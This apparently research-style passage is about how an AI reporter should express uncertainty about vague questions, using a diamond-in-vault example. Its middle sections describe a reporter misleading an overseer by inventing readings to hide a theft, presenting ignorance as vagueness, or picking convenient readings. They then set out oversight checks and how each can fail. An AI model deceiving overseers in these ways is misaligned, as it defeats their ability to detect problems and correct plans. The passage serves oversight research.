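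Intelligence reports may also give a confidence level, which is supposed to describe how sound the basis for an estimate is. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2014), in *Analytic Confidence*, distinguish three meanings: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable opinions range, and how much the estimate might change with new information. Confidence can be high in one sense and low in another. In the example of the opened vault with the powder, the evidence is complete and no further inspection would change the answer, but reasonable people could still give any probability from 0 to 1. An overseer who read only "low confidence" would probably order another inspection, which wouldn't help.

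In *Probability and confidence*, Duke (2023) tested whether readers can use confidence levels. In two experiments, 275 and 796 participants read judgments about three overseas military operations, estimated the probabilities and said whether they supported approving or delaying each operation. Some reports expressed probabilities only in phrases, while others added numerical ranges, in some versions adjusted to the analyst's confidence. The ranges helped people interpret the probability phrases but not the confidence levels. In a third experiment, with 510 participants, people's approval matched the stated confidence more closely when they were told the source of the analyst's uncertainty.

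Duke's third result is the best available reason to expect labels to help, since a label also tells the reader where a spread comes from. But participants in that experiment didn't have to decide what a word meant. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* reports that national security professionals responded differently to each of the three meanings of confidence, and that inexperienced forecasters could tell the meanings apart, so overseers may be able to learn one more distinction.

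The wording of the label can mislead readers. In the experiments in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, statements about "confidence" made people think about gaps in knowledge, while statements about "likelihood" made them think about chance. "I am 50–80% confident" would therefore suggest ignorance. A short tag such as "high indeterminacy" carries a different risk. In *Making sense of uncertainty*, Dieckmann, Peters and colleagues (2012) found that labelling uncertainty as high or low drew attention to it, but led some people to overweight it and make choices that didn't fit their own values.

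### Three reports on the same vault

The overseer's options depend on which report she receives.

| Report | What she can do with it | What she can't tell from it |
|---|---|---|
| "65%" | compare it with a threshold, or calculate one expected payoff | that the wording matters |
| "50–80%" | calculate a payoff for each end and plan for the worse one | whether to inspect the vault or define "diamond" |
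| "80% if powder counts, 50% if it does not" | choose a reading, or find out which one the contract uses | whether the list omits a reading |

Suppose she faces the same contract with the diamond's owner as before. If she reads "65%", she will approve the plan. Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) note in *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, a review of how people and language models express uncertainty, that listeners usually hear multiples of five as approximations. But even a reader who takes "65%" to mean anything from 60% to 70% will exclude both correct values.

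Given "50–80%", a cautious overseer will delay the plan. She may also pay for an inspection that finds powder but doesn't answer her question. Given the third report, she can read the contract first. She can then delay the plan if the contract requires a stone fit for display, or approve it if the contract covers the material in any form.

The third report could still be clearer, because a hurried reader might take "80% if powder counts" to mean that the probability is 80% if the vault contains powder. A safer version would be: "The probability is 80% counting powder as the diamond and 50% counting only an intact gem. The probability that the vault contains powder is 30%." When each reading counts an outcome that the other excludes, the report would also have to give the probability that the readings disagree.

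Researchers could test these formats by giving each participant one report and asking whether to inspect the vault, define a word or act immediately. Some participants would get a report about powder, and others a report with the same numbers about a faulty sensor. If the labels work, participants should ask for a definition in the powder case and an inspection in the sensor case.

### Hiding behind a wide set

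Even an overseer who reads sets correctly can be misled by a reporter. Ulmer and colleagues point out that speakers sometimes overstate or understate their confidence to produce the effect they want. Listeners guard against this by considering how reliable the source is and how plausible the claim is. Users of a language model are less able to do this, because they can assess its response but not the reasoning or intention behind it. Hedging also helps speakers avoid blame for being wrong, and a report of "0–100%" can't be wrong about any yes/no question.

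Suppose a thief has replaced the diamond with a glass copy, and the predictor's internal state represents this. The right answer to "Is the diamond in the vault?" is 0% on every admissible reading. A misleading reporter might instead output "100% if a replica counts as the diamond, 0% if it does not." Each number is correct for its reading, but the first reading is inadmissible. The overseer may then mistake a theft for a question about what "the diamond" means.

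A reporter could also present ignorance as vagueness. If it attributes a spread from 50% to 80% entirely to the vagueness of the word "diamond", the overseer has no reason to check the sensor that actually causes the spread. Or it could choose a convenient reading and report only "80%" for the first vault. This can happen without any intention to deceive if training rewards answers that get plans approved, since such training favours readings on which the plans look good.

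### Checks and how they fail

The simplest check is to fix the meaning and ask again. The overseer might say, "Count only an intact gem of that description." If the spread came only from the word's ambiguity, the report for the first vault should narrow to 50%. If it becomes "30–50%", the remaining spread is ignorance. In the theft case, ruling out replicas produces the answer 0%, so the overseer learns that the gem is gone.

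This check doesn't show that the original question was vague, since any invented reading also disappears once someone rules it out. The new definition may also be vague in some cases, such as when the gem is chipped. The overseer also has to choose the right definition. If she defined the diamond as "anything that looks like the diamond on camera", she would get 100% for the glass copy.

An overseer can also add determinate evidence, such as a dust sensor reading, in many similar vaults and compare the widths before and after. If the spread comes only from wording, such evidence can't reduce the width on average. A clear fall in the average therefore means that at least part of the spread was probably due to ignorance.

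A single vault isn't enough for this, because one result can narrow or widen the set a lot. In the dust sensor example, the average width stays at 0.3 only if alarms occur in 34% of vaults. In a sample with 10 alarms (width 0.79) and 90 silent sensors (width 0.05), the average would be about 0.12, and the overseer would wrongly suspect ignorance. She would make the same mistake if the reporter had misjudged how often the sensor fires.

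The check can also fail in the other direction, by mistaking ignorance for unclear wording. Width that comes from ignorance doesn't shrink if the evidence is uninformative, and dilation can make it grow whatever the result. A constant or rising width is therefore weak evidence that the wording is the cause.

The overseer can also ask logically linked questions, such as whether the diamond is in the vault and whether it is in the building, and check that the answers are consistent under each reading. The best linked questions avoid the vague word. For the first vault, the readings differ only over whether powder counts, so the probability that the vault contains powder must be 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. If the reporter gives 0.05, at least one of its three answers is wrong.

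Plain questions also make evasion harder. If a reporter has been hiding the theft and is asked whether the original gem's material is in the vault, it must either reveal the theft or give a false answer, which someone can sometimes check by opening the vault. Consistent answers can still be false, since a reporter that predicts what people would believe from the camera footage can be perfectly consistent about a diamond that is no longer there. An honest but unreliable language model may also answer these questions inconsistently through ordinary mistakes, so an inconsistency is a reason to investigate but not proof of deception.

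Finally, a person or a separate model could write the list of readings before seeing the reporter's probabilities and without knowing which readings would favour the plan. This would prevent the reporter from leaving out Reading B or adding a reading that counts replicas.

But the outsider may not think of the strange case. Someone who has never imagined a crushed diamond won't ask whether powder counts, and a second model trained on similar text may miss it too. One remedy is for the reporter to describe the possible contents of the vault in plain physical terms, and for the outsider to decide which readings of "diamond" those possibilities require. The reporter could still omit a possibility, but its description of the world would then be false, and the overseer might catch that with an inspection.

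### When readings multiply

The diamond question has two readings, but a plan for running a building may depend on many vague words. If ten words each have two readings, and these can be combined freely, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. Answering 100 questions under each combination would produce 102,400 answers, more than anyone could read. Twenty such words would give more than a million combinations.

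Many of the combinations never matter. A question that contains only two of the ten words needs four answers, because the other eight can't affect it. Links between words, such as "awake" and "asleep", reduce the number further. Definitions help most when the same words recur. If the overseer settles six of the ten words in advance, 16 combinations remain. But she has to define them before anyone knows which unusual cases will arise.

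A report can also include only the readings that change the decision. In the contract example, approving the plan is the best of the four acts whenever the probability is above 8/13 (about 0.62). If all 1,024 combinations give probabilities above this, the report needs only one sentence stating that and the lowest value. If approval stops being the best act only when three particular words all have their strict meanings, one sentence naming those words covers all 128 affected combinations, which differ only in the meanings of the other seven words.

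Overseers can sometimes find these readings without working through the whole list. Suppose each word has one reading that makes the claim harder to satisfy and another that makes it easier, whatever the other words mean. For "nobody is harmed", the harder reading counts more things as harm. Choosing the harder reading of every word gives the lowest probability, and choosing the easier reading gives the highest. If both are above 0.62, two calculations are enough to show that all 1,024 probabilities are. This shortcut doesn't work for crossing readings.

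Changing the reading of one word at a time takes 11 calculations, one for a starting combination and one for each word, but it can miss words that matter only together. "The diamond is in the vault or the strongroom" may stay true when either "vault" or "strongroom" is read strictly, but become false when both are. Random sampling can also miss a combination that matters. If one combination out of 1,024 changes the decision, a sample of 50 different combinations has about a 95% chance of missing it.

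The reporter also has to know what the decision is before leaving out readings. A report written for the contract might omit a distinction that an insurer needs a month later. The reporter could keep the world distribution and the definitions on file, so that anyone with a new decision can recalculate the answers. If the reporter decides which readings are relevant, it has another way to leave out an inconvenient one. The overseer should therefore set the threshold and have someone else recalculate a few of the omitted cases.
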